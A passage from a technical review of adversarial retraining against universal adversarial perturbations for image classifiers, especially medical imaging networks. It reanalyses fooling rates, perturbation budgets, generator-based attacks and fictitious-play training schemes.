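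Most of the remaining errors on retinal scans are normal retinas labeled as diabetic swelling. About 40% of the normal retinas, or some 336 of 840, received this label, accounting for roughly three quarters of the 440 changed labels. The perturbation changed only about 4% of labels in the other three classes combined. Patients with healthy eyes would thus face most of the remaining risk, which the 13.1% average does not show.

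### Why 46.7% can mean that everything lands in one class

The fall from 81.7% to 46.7% on chest X-rays may be a smaller improvement than it looks. Hirano and colleagues report that after the fifth round the attacked network labelled most images normal, regardless of what they showed.

Suppose the network labels 270 images in a test set normal and 270 pneumonia. The table shows what different perturbations would do.

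| Effect of the perturbation | Normal labels changed | Pneumonia labels changed | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sends every image to "normal" | 0 | 270 | 50% |
| Changes half of each class | 135 | 135 | 50% |
| Reverses every label | 270 | 270 | 100% |

If a perturbation makes the classifier label every image "normal", the half it already labeled "normal" don't count as fooled. The fooling rate is then only 50%, even though the classifier detects no pneumonia.

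The measured fooling rate fits this explanation even more closely. Under weak random noise, the network before retraining classified 47.2% of the 540 test images, or about 255, as pneumonia. If the retrained network divides clean images in roughly the same way, an attack that made it classify every image as "normal" would have a fooling rate of about 47.2%. The measured rate was 46.7%, or 252 images, which is three fewer.

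In any balanced two-class task, a fooling rate of 50% also means that the attacked network's output carries no information about the label it would have given the clean image. Let a be the share of "normal" labels that the attack changes and b the share of "pneumonia" labels that it changes. The fooling rate is (a + b)/2, so it equals 50% exactly when a = 1 − b. The attacked network then answers "pneumonia" equally often for images it had labeled normal (a share a) and images it had labeled pneumonia (a share 1 − b).

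At 81.7%, the output was mostly wrong but still informative, because anyone who knew about the attack could have reversed the output and recovered most of the original labels. After retraining, reversing it would not help. Accuracy under attack probably rose from around 18% to around 53%, but always answering "normal" would score 50%.

Networks can have the same fooling rate without retraining. The 2021 study also attacked VGG16 and VGG19 on the chest X-rays before any retraining, and measured fooling rates of 49.8% and 49.3%. VGG16 put most images in the pneumonia class, and VGG19 put most in the normal class. The fooling rate on chest X-rays is therefore weak evidence for Hirano and colleagues' description of these architectures as relatively robust.

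Changing the attack can have this effect too. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, attacked the same kinds of networks using only their confidence scores. Their method adds small random changes to a pattern and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in its original labels. On the chest X-rays, the method's fooling rate levelled off at about 50%, and the network classified most images as pneumonia.

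Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed perturbations from everyday photographs instead of X-rays and also reached about 50%, this time with most images classified as "normal". They explain that the networks assigned about 80% of the photographs to pneumonia, so an algorithm designed to change as many labels as possible pushed images towards "normal".

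The fall on chest X-rays may therefore reflect a change in the kind of failure more than a gain in robustness. After retraining, the attack could no longer reverse both labels, at least for this algorithm, but the network still missed nearly every case of pneumonia under attack.

### The changing dominant class on skin photographs

The skin network improved least, and its dominant class kept changing. Before retraining, the perturbation made the network classify most images as one of two rare classes, actinic keratosis (which here includes early, superficial cancers) or dermatofibroma (a benign growth). The dominant class was actinic keratosis after the third round, benign keratosis after the fourth, and melanoma after the fifth.

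The choice of dominant class limits the fooling rate, as it does on chest X-rays, but here the classes differ greatly in size. Only 137 of the 3,015 test images show actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, while 335 show melanoma. If the network's labels for clean images roughly match the true ones, an attack that made it label every image as one of the first two classes would change at least 95% of labels. An attack that made it label every image as melanoma would change about 89%.

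The fooling rate fell by 10 points, from 92.2% to 82.1%, while this limit fell by about seven points. More than half of the apparent improvement could come from the switch to a more common class. The fresh perturbation still reached more than 90% of the fooling rate that classifying every image as melanoma would produce.

The sequence of classes also suggests why repeated retraining fails. Actinic keratosis was dominant again after three rounds, so a round of retraining does not seem to permanently block perturbations towards one class. Either the network had never become robust to perturbations towards that class, or later training had undone the protection, as may also have happened in VGG-F's second round. When the current perturbations all push images towards benign keratosis, nothing in the training data maintains resistance to those that push towards actinic keratosis.

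The results don't show which explanation is right. One could find out by saving the perturbations from every round and retesting them on the final network. If the old ones worked, the network would have forgotten its earlier training. If they failed while new ones for the same class succeeded, the network would have learned only individual patterns. Hirano and colleagues report neither measurement.

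### The COVID-19 network and a problem of definition

Untargeted perturbations initially had a reported fooling rate of 87.4% on COVIDNet-CXR Small, which classified almost all the perturbed images as COVID-19. The rate fell to 22.1% over five rounds of retraining, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%.

Unlike the 2021 study, the paper defines the fooling rate as the share of attacked images whose predicted label differs from the true label, so 22.1% is an error rate. If the classifier mislabels about 10% of clean images, the perturbation adds only about 12 percentage points.

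However, some of the paper's other figures do not fit this definition. With random noise at half the budget, the reported fooling rate is 1.3%, or three of the 231 test images. The network misclassifies about 17 of them without any noise, so under this definition the weak noise would have had to correct most of its mistakes. The rate more plausibly counts changed labels. This would also fit the 87.4%, which is 202 images. The network assigned 29 images to COVID-19 under the same weak noise, and if those kept that label and all the others changed, the count would be 202.

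The published figures may therefore be ordinary fooling rates, despite the stated definition. If so, the 22.1% does not include errors on clean images, and the remaining effect of the attack is larger than the 12 points above.

The test set had only 231 images, so the sampling error on 22.1% is about 5 points either way, and the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 27%. Random noise at the full budget had a rate of 13.4%, with an error of about 4 points. The fresh perturbation probably remained more harmful than noise, but the measured gap is only about 20 images. The comparison is also imperfect because Hirano and colleagues measured the effect of noise on the network before retraining, and retraining may have changed that effect.

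As on retinal scans, most of the remaining errors are in one class. The attacked network still misclassified 45% of the pneumonia images, but it classified almost all the normal and COVID-19 images correctly. The test set has 100 pneumonia images, so the 45% has a sampling error of about 10 points. Even at 35%, a patient with ordinary pneumonia would have a high chance of a wrong result.

### Targeted attacks

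Both studies also retrained networks against targeted perturbations. All ten perturbations in a pool aimed at the same class, as did the fresh perturbation. In the 2021 study, the target was the most serious diagnosis in each data set.

| Data set | Target class | Success before | Success after five rounds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | Melanoma | 94.4% | about 30% | about 10% |
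| Retinal scans | Abnormal vessel growth | 95.9% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | Pneumonia | 93.3% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 84.0% | 16.5% | 12.6% |

The baseline is the share of images classified as the target class without an attack or, in the COVID-19 study, under random noise. It matters because the targeted success rate includes images that already belonged to that class. On chest X-rays, a 50% success rate for the untargeted attack meant that almost no correct pneumonia diagnoses remained, while the same rate for the targeted attack meant that the attack had changed almost nothing.

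The formula (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the targeted success rate and b is the baseline, separates the attack's effect from the baseline by estimating the share of images outside the target class that the perturbation moves into it. This share falls from about 94% to about 22% on skin photographs and from 82% to about 4% on the COVID-19 network, where the remaining difference of nine images is within the sampling error.

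After five rounds, the skin network still labelled 30% of ordinary moles as melanoma under the fresh perturbation. The test set has 2,016 ordinary moles, so that is about 600 false alarms, though a few would probably occur without the attack.

These results are much better than the untargeted ones, but the 2021 paper's abstract understates them, saying that retraining increased robustness in only very few cases. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a later survey, repeats that judgement and says retraining largely failed. That judgement is fair for untargeted attacks on skin photographs and chest X-rays, but not for targeted attacks or for retinal scans.

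The targeted test could be expected to give better results, though, because its budgets were half as large as in the untargeted test for every data set except the retinal scans. The attacker also had less freedom, because both the pool and the fresh perturbation targeted one class known in advance. A network could pass by becoming less likely to give that diagnosis under small changes. An attacker could choose another class, but neither study tested the retrained networks that way. This omission is particularly important for skin photographs, where untargeted attacks kept finding new dominant classes.

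### Possible reasons for the spread between data sets

In the 2021 study, the same architecture and recipe produced final fooling rates from 13.1% to 82.1%, so the architecture alone cannot explain the differences. The studies were not designed to find the cause, so the explanations below are conjectures, and the data are evidence against some of them.

Hirano and colleagues argue that class imbalance in the skin data made the network vulnerable, because an algorithm that maximises the fooling rate gains most by pushing images into rare classes. Class imbalance may well explain the dominant classes before retraining, but it does not predict where retraining works. Retraining succeeded on the balanced retinal scans and on the COVID-19 data, the least balanced of all, but did poorly on the unbalanced skin photographs and the balanced pneumonia X-rays.

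The final rates do not consistently rise or fall with the number of classes either. In order from two classes to seven, they are 46.7%, 22.1%, 13.1% and 82.1%. But the number of classes affects what each rate means, as the two-class example shows, so comparing the rates directly exaggerates some differences and hides others. The amount of training data might account for the weak result on chest X-rays, where each pattern appeared on only about 90 images per epoch. It cannot explain the gap between skin and retina, where each pattern appeared on 350 and 392 images per epoch, respectively.

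The perturbation budget fits the results better. The percentages are misleading because the retinal scans are much darker than the other images, so 6% of their average norm is small in absolute terms. Dividing each Euclidean budget by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the typical change per value. This assumes one value per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour.

| Data set | Typical change per pixel value (0 to 255) | Rate after five rounds |
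|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 6.6 | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 5.5 | 46.7% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | at most 4.7 | 22.1% |
| Retinal scans | 3.0 | 13.1% |

The order is the same in both columns. VGG-F, with a budget of 10 per value and a final rate of 80.0% after two rounds, broadly fits this pattern. So do the better results of the targeted attacks, at half the budget on skin and chest images. A network could plausibly learn to resist small perturbations and still fail against larger ones. But four data sets with different tasks, norms and networks are very little evidence, and the order of the middle two depends on the greyscale assumption. Repeating the five rounds on one data set at several budgets would test this directly.

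Another possibility is that the vulnerability has different origins in different data sets. Hirano and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for Inception V3 also fooled other architectures. The average fooling rate was about 45% on skin photographs, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans, the same order as in the retraining results. If a perturbation works on only one network, it may exploit accidental features of that network's weights, which fine-tuning could plausibly remove. One that works on many networks probably exploits something they all learn from the data, which would be harder to remove. The ImageNet perturbations in the 2016 study also carried over well between networks, and retraining helped little there. The perturbation budget could also explain this pattern, since larger perturbations tend to fool more networks.

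### Whether the fresh perturbations were strong enough

The strength of the attack matters mainly for the good results, such as the 13.1% on retinal scans, which a stronger attack could raise. A stronger attack would not lower the 82.1% on skin photographs.

The rule for accepting a step is a particular concern. The algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero, tries one fast gradient step on each image, and discards the step if it is too short to change the label. Retraining might move the decision boundaries slightly away from the images, so that no single step reaches them. The perturbation would then stay at zero through all 15 iterations, even if several steps in a row would have crossed the boundary well within the budget. An untargeted attack that stalls this way has a fooling rate of zero, and a targeted one has a success rate equal to the baseline.

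The targeted results on retinal scans and chest X-rays are at the baseline, which could mean either that the networks are robust or that the algorithm stalled. The papers do not report the size of the final perturbations, which would help to distinguish the two. The algorithm cannot have stalled completely on the untargeted retinal test, because the perturbation still changed 13.1% of labels, compared with 1.0% for noise on the original network.

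The right step length can also vary a lot between networks. Minagi and colleagues searched for the value that worked best when they computed perturbations from everyday photographs. It was 0.0005 for the skin network that started from ImageNet weights and ten times as much, 0.0050, for a network with the same architecture that they trained from scratch. They doubled the budget for the second network, which may account for some of the difference. The 2021 retraining study gives a single step length, 0.0024, for all its attacks and does not mention adjusting it after retraining.

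A weak attack can make an undefended network seem more robust than a retrained one. On the retinal scans, Koga and Takemoto attacked an undefended ResNet50 using only its confidence scores and a Euclidean budget of 8%. The fooling rate was 5.5%, lower than the 13.1% for the retrained Inception V3. But the gradient-based attack in the 2021 study had fooled ResNet50 on 71.2% of the images with a budget of only 6%.

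The perturbations that Minagi and colleagues computed from everyday photographs would be a useful test for the retrained networks. They changed about 80% of labels on the skin photographs and looked different from perturbations computed from medical images. On retinal scans, the two kinds also had different dominant classes. Resisting both kinds would be stronger evidence of robustness than resisting only the kind used in retraining. The group did not run this test.

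### Later work with stronger attacks

No later medical-imaging study appears to have repeated the five-round experiment with a stronger attack. The closest recent work comes from digital pathology, where large general-purpose networks turn microscope images of tissue into numerical features for other programs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a universal perturbation for one such network, UNI2-h. Their algorithm takes many small gradient steps to make the features of the perturbed image as different as possible from those of the original. It can keep a step even if the step doesn't change a label.

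The perturbation, which changed each pixel value by at most 20, reduced accuracy on nine tissue classes from 97.37% to 12.27%. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect. The limit is about four times that of the COVID-19 study, so the figures do not show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the better algorithm.

The same pattern also worked on networks that Wang and colleagues had not designed it for. It cut the accuracy of one, Virchow2, from 97.23% to 25.52%. If perturbations that carry over between networks are harder to train away, these networks would be difficult to defend by retraining. Wang and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that developers could "vaccinate" their models by using such perturbations in training, but they do not test the idea.

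Generating the attack patterns for that test would take fairly little compute. One pattern took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card, so the 55 needed for five rounds would take about 12 hours. Fine-tuning networks of this size would take more compute.

Recent results with other attacks are encouraging. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested a network that finds faint objects in CT scans of an artificial test body. Adversarial training reduced the success of optimisation-based attacks from nearly 50% to 7% for classification, and to 13% when the training also covered localisation, without harming performance. Such attacks usually compute a separate perturbation for each image. A network that resists them at a given budget should also resist universal perturbations of the same size, since a per-image attacker could use a universal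 perturbation. These results do not show whether training with a stored pool of ten universal perturbations can provide similar protection, and for medical images the only evidence on that is still the two studies from Takemoto's group.

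## Retraining on images from a perturbation generator

Instead of storing ten patterns, a defender can train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. It turns random numbers into a perturbation, and different numbers can give different perturbations. The supply is practically unlimited, so having only ten patterns can no longer explain a weak result. However, the generator learns from the network as it was before retraining, so its perturbations may be just as outdated as a stored list.

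### How a generator learns to make perturbations

The GAP method from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) trains the generator against a target network whose weights stay fixed.

1. Draw a random pattern the size of an image and keep it for the whole of training.
2. Pass it through the generator to get a perturbation.
3. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit.
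4. Add it to training images, cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and run the images through the target network.
5. Compute a fooling loss and adjust the generator's weights to reduce it.

The fooling loss is −log H, where H is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target network assigns to the true class, so the generator reduces its loss by making the true class less probable. If that probability is 90%, H is about 0.11 and the loss is about 2.25. If it is 1%, H is about 4.6 and the loss is about −1.5.

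Step 5 uses the target network's gradients, so training the generator is a white-box attack, although the trained generator works without the target network. On VGG-16, with a maximum-norm budget of 10, GAP had a fooling rate of 83.7%, compared with 78.8% for the 2016 algorithm.

Poursaeed and colleagues note that changing the input pattern gives a diverse set of perturbations, but they keep one pattern during training. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) instead draw 100 new random numbers each time, so their generator learns to produce many perturbations. This did not weaken the attack on VGG-19 with CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate was 66.6% with changing input and 66.1% with fixed input.

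It is less clear how different the perturbations are from one another. Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of them with a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The score never rose above 0.8 during training, and the pixel differences kept growing. They conclude that the generator produces distinct perturbations but acknowledge that the structural similarity is high. According to their paper, the generator's loss in *NAG* (2017) has an extra term that rewards diversity. Both *NAG* and the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* recommend using such generators to produce examples for adversarial training.

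### Retraining on GAP images

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested retraining with GAP on two data sets. They used a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet for TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The perturbations had a maximum norm of at most 10. They kept all the original training images, added between 9,000 and 100,000 perturbed ones, and retrained the classifier.

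| Data set | Perturbed images added | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 92.37% | not reported | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 90.52% | 86.64% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,500 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 92.4% | 90.18% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.25% | 91.09% | 13% |
| TinyImageNet | none | 72.42% | not reported | 92% |
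| TinyImageNet | 25,000 | 72% | 65% | 24% |
| TinyImageNet | 50,000 | 72.1% | 66% | 22% |
| TinyImageNet | 75,000 | 72% | 66% | 23% |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 72.4% | 66% | 22% |

These fooling ratios are far below the 76.2% for VGG-F after one round, and clean accuracy barely changed. Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining easily defends networks against such attacks.

Thakur and colleagues varied the number of images but probably not the number of patterns. They describe the generator's output as one fixed pattern that they can add to any image, and they don't mention generating others. If they used only one, the classifier had at least 9,000 examples of it to learn from, which would explain why even the smallest sets worked well. The training data would also be less varied than data made with a pool of ten patterns.

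Thakur and colleagues never state that they retrained the generator on the retrained classifier. They mention "re-attacking" the classifier, but their explanation of the results suggests that the generator stayed the same. They call GAP a black-box attack and argue that other attacks kept working because they could use the retrained network's gradients. A retrained generator would have used those gradients too. The low fooling ratios therefore show only that the classifier recognises known perturbations.

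The paper does not define the fooling ratio, and the reported values leave some doubt about what the ratio measures. An image's predicted label can change only if the network misclassifies the clean version, the perturbed version or both. With 9,000 added images, the two error rates are 9.48% and 13.36%, so at most 22.84% of labels could change, but the reported ratio is 26%. With 12,500 images, the limit is 20% and the reported ratio is 24%. Thakur and colleagues may have measured the ratio on different images or with a different perturbation, or they may have defined it differently.

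They also retrained the CIFAR-10 network on three per-image attacks and ran each attack again on the new weights. One was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation. These are the results with 50,000 added images.

| Attack | Fooling ratio before | Accuracy on old perturbed images after | Fooling ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.09% | 13% |
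| Fast gradient sign | 92.82% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.13% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

In all four cases, the retrained networks classified about 90% of the old perturbed images correctly, but the repeated attacks changed between 45% and 99% of labels. Accuracy on old perturbed images therefore did not predict how well the network would withstand a new attack.

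However, the two 99% figures exaggerate the failure. DeepFool enlarges its perturbation until the label changes, so it almost always succeeds, even if retraining has forced it to make much larger changes. The size of the perturbation, which the original DeepFool experiments used, would have been a better measure. Fast gradient sign has a fixed step length, so its result is easier to interpret. Retraining roughly halved its success, a real but partial improvement.

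### Region adversarial training

*Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) also lacks this test. Its method, region adversarial training, starts from a universal perturbation targeted at one class and aims to strengthen the network's boundary around that class. The method does not use a generator.

Wang and colleagues compute the pattern with a targeted version of the 2016 loop that cuts the pattern back to the budget only at regular intervals. They then add the pattern to every training image that the network assigns to a class other than the target, leave images of the target class clean, and retrain for 50 epochs.

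They report accuracy on perturbed test images for each of the ten target classes.

| Data set | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy under attack before | Accuracy under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 3.09% on average | over 98% for every class |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.74% | 10.34% on average | over 72% for every class |

On CIFAR-10 this is close to the accuracy on clean images. But Wang and colleagues don't describe computing a new perturbation for the retrained network, so these figures, like those for GAP, measure resistance to known perturbations.

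They also claim robustness to fast gradient sign attacks, which were not used in retraining. They generated 1,000 targeted images for each class and measured accuracy on "these" images before and after retraining. Accuracy rose by an average of about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 92 on MNIST. The wording implies that the images were the same both times, so they exploited the network's weights from before retraining. The CIFAR-10 network that Thakur and colleagues retrained correctly classified 90% of the fast gradient sign images made before retraining, but repeating the attack on the retrained network still changed 45% of labels. Training on universal perturbations may well help against other attacks, but this test can't show by how much.

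Part of the gain could also come from the change in weights alone. Wang and colleagues tested their perturbations on other CIFAR-10 networks that had received no defensive training. The targeted success rate averaged about 41% and ranged from 26% to 63% across pairs of networks. A perturbation computed for one set of weights can therefore lose much of its effect on another. Fifty more epochs of training on clean images might also have weakened the old perturbations, but the study has no such control.

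Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the weights but can submit images and see the outputs. Koga and Takemoto's attack needs no more than that, so this attacker could still build a new pattern for the retrained network.

A test with fresh perturbations might still have gone well. Takemoto's group got its best results when both the pool and the fresh perturbation targeted a single class, and region adversarial training uses the same arrangement. Region adversarial training also has a narrower aim than protecting the whole network. For a traffic sign classifier, for example, preventing one dangerous mistake may matter more than a small improvement everywhere. Even then, a useful evaluation would recompute the perturbation for the protected class.

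### Twenty rounds with new generators

Hayes and Danezis trained new generators against retrained networks to check a recent claim that adversarial training eliminates universal perturbations on CIFAR-10. In their tests, the claim held for perturbations made before retraining, but a generator trained against the retrained network could still fool it.

They then repeated the cycle 20 times on VGG-19 with CIFAR-10 images. In each round they trained a generator against the current network, used it to perturb training images, and retrained the network on a loss combining clean and perturbed images. They reasoned that if adversarial training were a real defence, the error rate under new attacks should approach zero over many rounds.

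After each retraining, the network classified nearly all of the current generator's images correctly, but the next generator's images fooled it again. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last. Hayes and Danezis report that the cycle then reached an equilibrium, with neither side improving further.

They don't say whether the 25% reduction is relative or in percentage points. In their separate attack experiment, the generator gave VGG-19 an error rate of 66.6%. From there, a relative reduction would leave an error rate of about 50%, and a reduction in percentage points would leave about 42%. Both are far above the network's 8.8% error rate on clean images. A relative reduction would be similar in size to that of the first round on VGG-F, where the fooling rate fell by 19% of its original value.

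This experiment measured how well the retrained network resisted the perturbations it was trained on, a result that is missing for VGG-F. Hayes and Danezis's network became almost completely resistant to those perturbations but remained vulnerable to new ones, so too little training is not a good explanation for the failure on CIFAR-10. A shortage of patterns is not a good explanation either, unless the generator's outputs were so similar that they amounted to only a few.

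Each round could also have undone earlier protection, as may have happened with VGG-F and the skin network. Hayes and Danezis took their procedure from *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017), which describes 80 rounds of fast gradient sign attacks and retraining on handwritten digits. These were per-image perturbations, but Hamm and Mehra also tested retrained networks against attacks from other rounds. A network typically resisted the attack it had just trained on but could still fail against others, including older ones.

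The long run did help somewhat. After 80 rounds, the digit network was moderately robust both to the last fast gradient sign attack it had trained on and to a new one. The 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 may have been too few, although the equilibrium is evidence against this. The tasks and attacks also differ too much for a direct comparison.

Hamm and Mehra explain the problem mathematically. Let u be the network's weights, Z the perturbed images and f the average loss. Retraining treats Z as fixed and adjusts u to reduce f. But an attacker will compute new images for the new weights, so Z depends on u, and the full rate of change is

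df/du = ∂f/∂u + (∂Z/∂u)(∂f/∂Z)

Ordinary retraining uses only the first term. The second term describes how the attack changes with the weights. For an attack that takes one gradient step, Hamm and Mehra show that including this term is equivalent to adding a penalty for large input gradients to the loss. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and therefore less vulnerable to gradient attacks.

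Training alternated between computing new perturbations and updating the weights with this penalty. The resulting digit network was more robust to new fast gradient sign attacks than the network from the 80-round cycle. But it was less robust to attacks from a trained perturbation network, so recomputing one kind of attack during training did not protect equally well against another.

### The Universal Adversarial Augmenter

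A more recent method keeps the generator fixed but trains it differently. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to produce perturbed training images without computing new attacks throughout training. Their Universal Adversarial Augmenter is a generator that takes an image and returns a perturbation for it. The transformation is universal because the same generator is used for every image, though each image gets its own perturbation.

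Wang and colleagues first train the generator for ten epochs to raise a classifier's loss, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They give the classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch and keep them fixed until the next, so the generator cannot adapt to one particular set of weights. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the generator learn patterns tied to the data. However, a classifier with random weights has not yet learned anything about the data, so it is not obvious why those patterns should resemble attacks on a trained network.

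They then freeze the generator and use it to perturb the training images of a new classifier, which they train from scratch for 100 epochs. Their best version also varies the images with two standard methods, RandomErasing, which blanks out part of an image, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies. It also uses soft labels, which assign most of the probability to the true class and share the rest among the others.

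The tests used per-image perturbations to attack the finished classifier. The main white-box attacks were fast gradient sign (with and without a random starting point), Carlini-Wagner, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. The tests also included a black-box attack that alters individual pixels. The table compares several training methods on CIFAR-10 using the WRN-34-10 network.

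| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under fast gradient sign | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | not reported |
| Augmenter alone | 89.37% | 39.93% | 25.06% | not reported |
| RandomErasing and AugMix | 92.61% | 46.93% | 33.58% | not reported |
| Augmenter, RandomErasing and AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |
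| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |

The best version also had 46.92% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 52.91% under the pixel attack. For PGD, the paper gives 51.17% in one place and 48.83% in another for what appears to be the same combination.

Much of this robustness comes from image augmentation and soft labels rather than the generator. RandomErasing and AugMix with soft labels reach 33.58% accuracy under PGD, and adding the generator raises this by 15 to 18 points. Adding soft labels to RandAugment, another way of varying images, raised accuracy under fast gradient sign from 6.37% to 43.48%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to smoother decision boundaries, but gradient masking could also produce such a large jump.

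Adversarial training with PGD computes new perturbations for the current weights throughout training. Its accuracy under PGD was 19 points higher, though Wang and colleagues point out that it had trained on the same ten-step attack. It also lost almost 14 points of clean accuracy and took about 50% longer. With RandAugment in place of RandomErasing and AugMix, the augmenter took only about two hours, but its accuracy under PGD was 33.61%. RandomErasing and AugMix therefore probably took up most of the best version's seven hours.

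Some of the results raise doubts about the attacks. PGD should usually be stronger than fast gradient sign at the same budget, yet the network trained with PGD did much better against PGD (68.00%) than against fast gradient sign (48.95%). The paper does not state the test budgets, and a difference between them could explain this. PGD may also have been too weak for some networks, since an undefended ResNet-18 kept 20.93% accuracy under it, compared with 1.15% for an undefended ResNet-50.

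Even so, the white-box attacks used the gradients of the finished classifier, so they are a better test than the generator's own images. Wang and colleagues did not test a universal perturbation. The 48.83% would be a lower limit for accuracy under a universal perturbation within the same budget only if PGD had found a successful perturbation for every image that has one.

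## Keeping every earlier perturbation in the training data: fictitious play

In the repeated retraining experiments on VGG-F and on CIFAR-10, each round trained the network on perturbations computed for its latest version and dropped the older ones. If a network loses its resistance to perturbations that are no longer in its training data, an obvious remedy is to keep them all. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) added one new universal perturbation to the training data in every round and kept all the earlier ones. The idea comes from fictitious play, a procedure for solving games that George Brown published in 1951. In their tests, this made networks more robust to new perturbations, but a later replication on CIFAR-10 got better results in much less time by training on per-image perturbations.

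### Retraining as a game

Pérolat and colleagues describe a zero-sum game between a classifier, which chooses a network f, and a "conman", which chooses a universal perturbation ξ within the budget. The classifier tries to minimize L(f, D_ξ), the network's average loss on the training images when every image is perturbed by ξ, and the conman tries to maximize it.

The usual way to write the defender's problem is

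min over f of max over ξ of L(f, D_ξ)

Here the attacker moves second and already knows f. Pérolat and colleagues instead have both players move simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice, and allow them to choose at random. The solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. It is called mixed if the players randomise.

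Fictitious play differs from ordinary retraining in that each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's moves so far, not just to the latest one.

### A toy game with two directions

Suppose the attacker can perturb images in only two directions, A and B, and a classifier can guard against only one of them. A perturbation in the guarded direction fools the classifier on 20% of inputs, and a perturbation in the other direction fools it on 80%.

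| | Classifier guards A | Classifier guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in direction A | 20% | 80% |
| Attack in direction B | 80% | 20% |

Suppose a classifier is robust to perturbations in direction A. The attacker chooses direction B and fools it on 80% of inputs. The defender retrains on that perturbation, and the new classifier is robust to B but no longer to A. A test with the stored perturbation would show the fooling rate falling from 80% to 20%, but the attacker's new perturbation is in direction A and fools the classifier on 80% of inputs again. If the defender trains only on the latest attack, each new perturbation will have the same 80% fooling rate.

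The defender can do better by keeping both classifiers and tossing a fair coin for each input to choose between them. The attacker may know about the coin but must not see how it lands. An attack in either direction then has a fooling rate of 80% on half the inputs and 20% on the other half, for an average of 50%. If the defender guards A with probability q, an attack in direction A has a fooling rate of 80 − 60q percent and one in direction B has 20 + 60q percent. The larger of the two is smallest at q = ½, so even odds are best for the defender. An attacker who also picks A or B with equal probability gets 50% whichever classifier the defender uses, so these two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

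Fictitious play finds the even mixture by itself. In the table, a player with two equally good answers chooses the one it did not use last time.

| Round | New classifier guards | Best attack on all classifiers so far | Fooling rate for a random choice among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | A or B | 50% |
| 3 | A | B | 60% |
| 4 | B | A or B | 50% |
| 5 | A | B | 56% |

By round 101 the rate is 50.3%. But the individual classifiers never improve. An attacker who knows which one is in use still fools it on 80% of inputs, so all of the gain comes from choosing the classifier at random and hiding the choice.

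*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) has a similar example with actual classifiers. Half of the inputs are at 0 and labelled negative, and a quarter each are at −1 and +1 and labelled positive. One classifier gives the positive label only to inputs below −½, the other only to inputs above ½. Without an attack, each is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. An attacker who can move every input by up to 1 can make either classifier wrong on all of them, but if the defender chooses between the two at random with equal probability, the attacker can make it wrong on only three quarters on average. The attacker has to randomise too, because if it always moved the inputs at 0 to +1, a defender who knew this could use the first classifier and be wrong on only half. The attacker here perturbs each input separately, but the same reasoning applies to universal perturbations.

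The toy game shows why the gains from separate rounds may not add up. A real network is more complicated, since it has far more than two vulnerable directions and may learn to resist several at once. Still, we would expect a cycle like this to produce both the lack of progress in VGG-F's second round and the return of an old dominant class on the skin photographs.

A cycle doesn't prove that every individual network is vulnerable. In the toy game no good single classifier exists, but *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analyses a simple game where one does. Some input features in this game are non-robust, meaning that they help predict the label but an attacker can manipulate them to mislead the classifier. The game has a unique equilibrium without randomness, in which the classifier gives the non-robust features zero weight, yet alternating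 best answers may never settle. If the fooling rate stops falling after a round or two, the cause may therefore be the training procedure and not the networks.

### From many classifiers to one network

Let D₀ be the clean training data, Dᵢ the same data with the perturbation ξᵢ added, and fᵢ the classifier from round i. In round n of exact fictitious play, the players solve these two problems:

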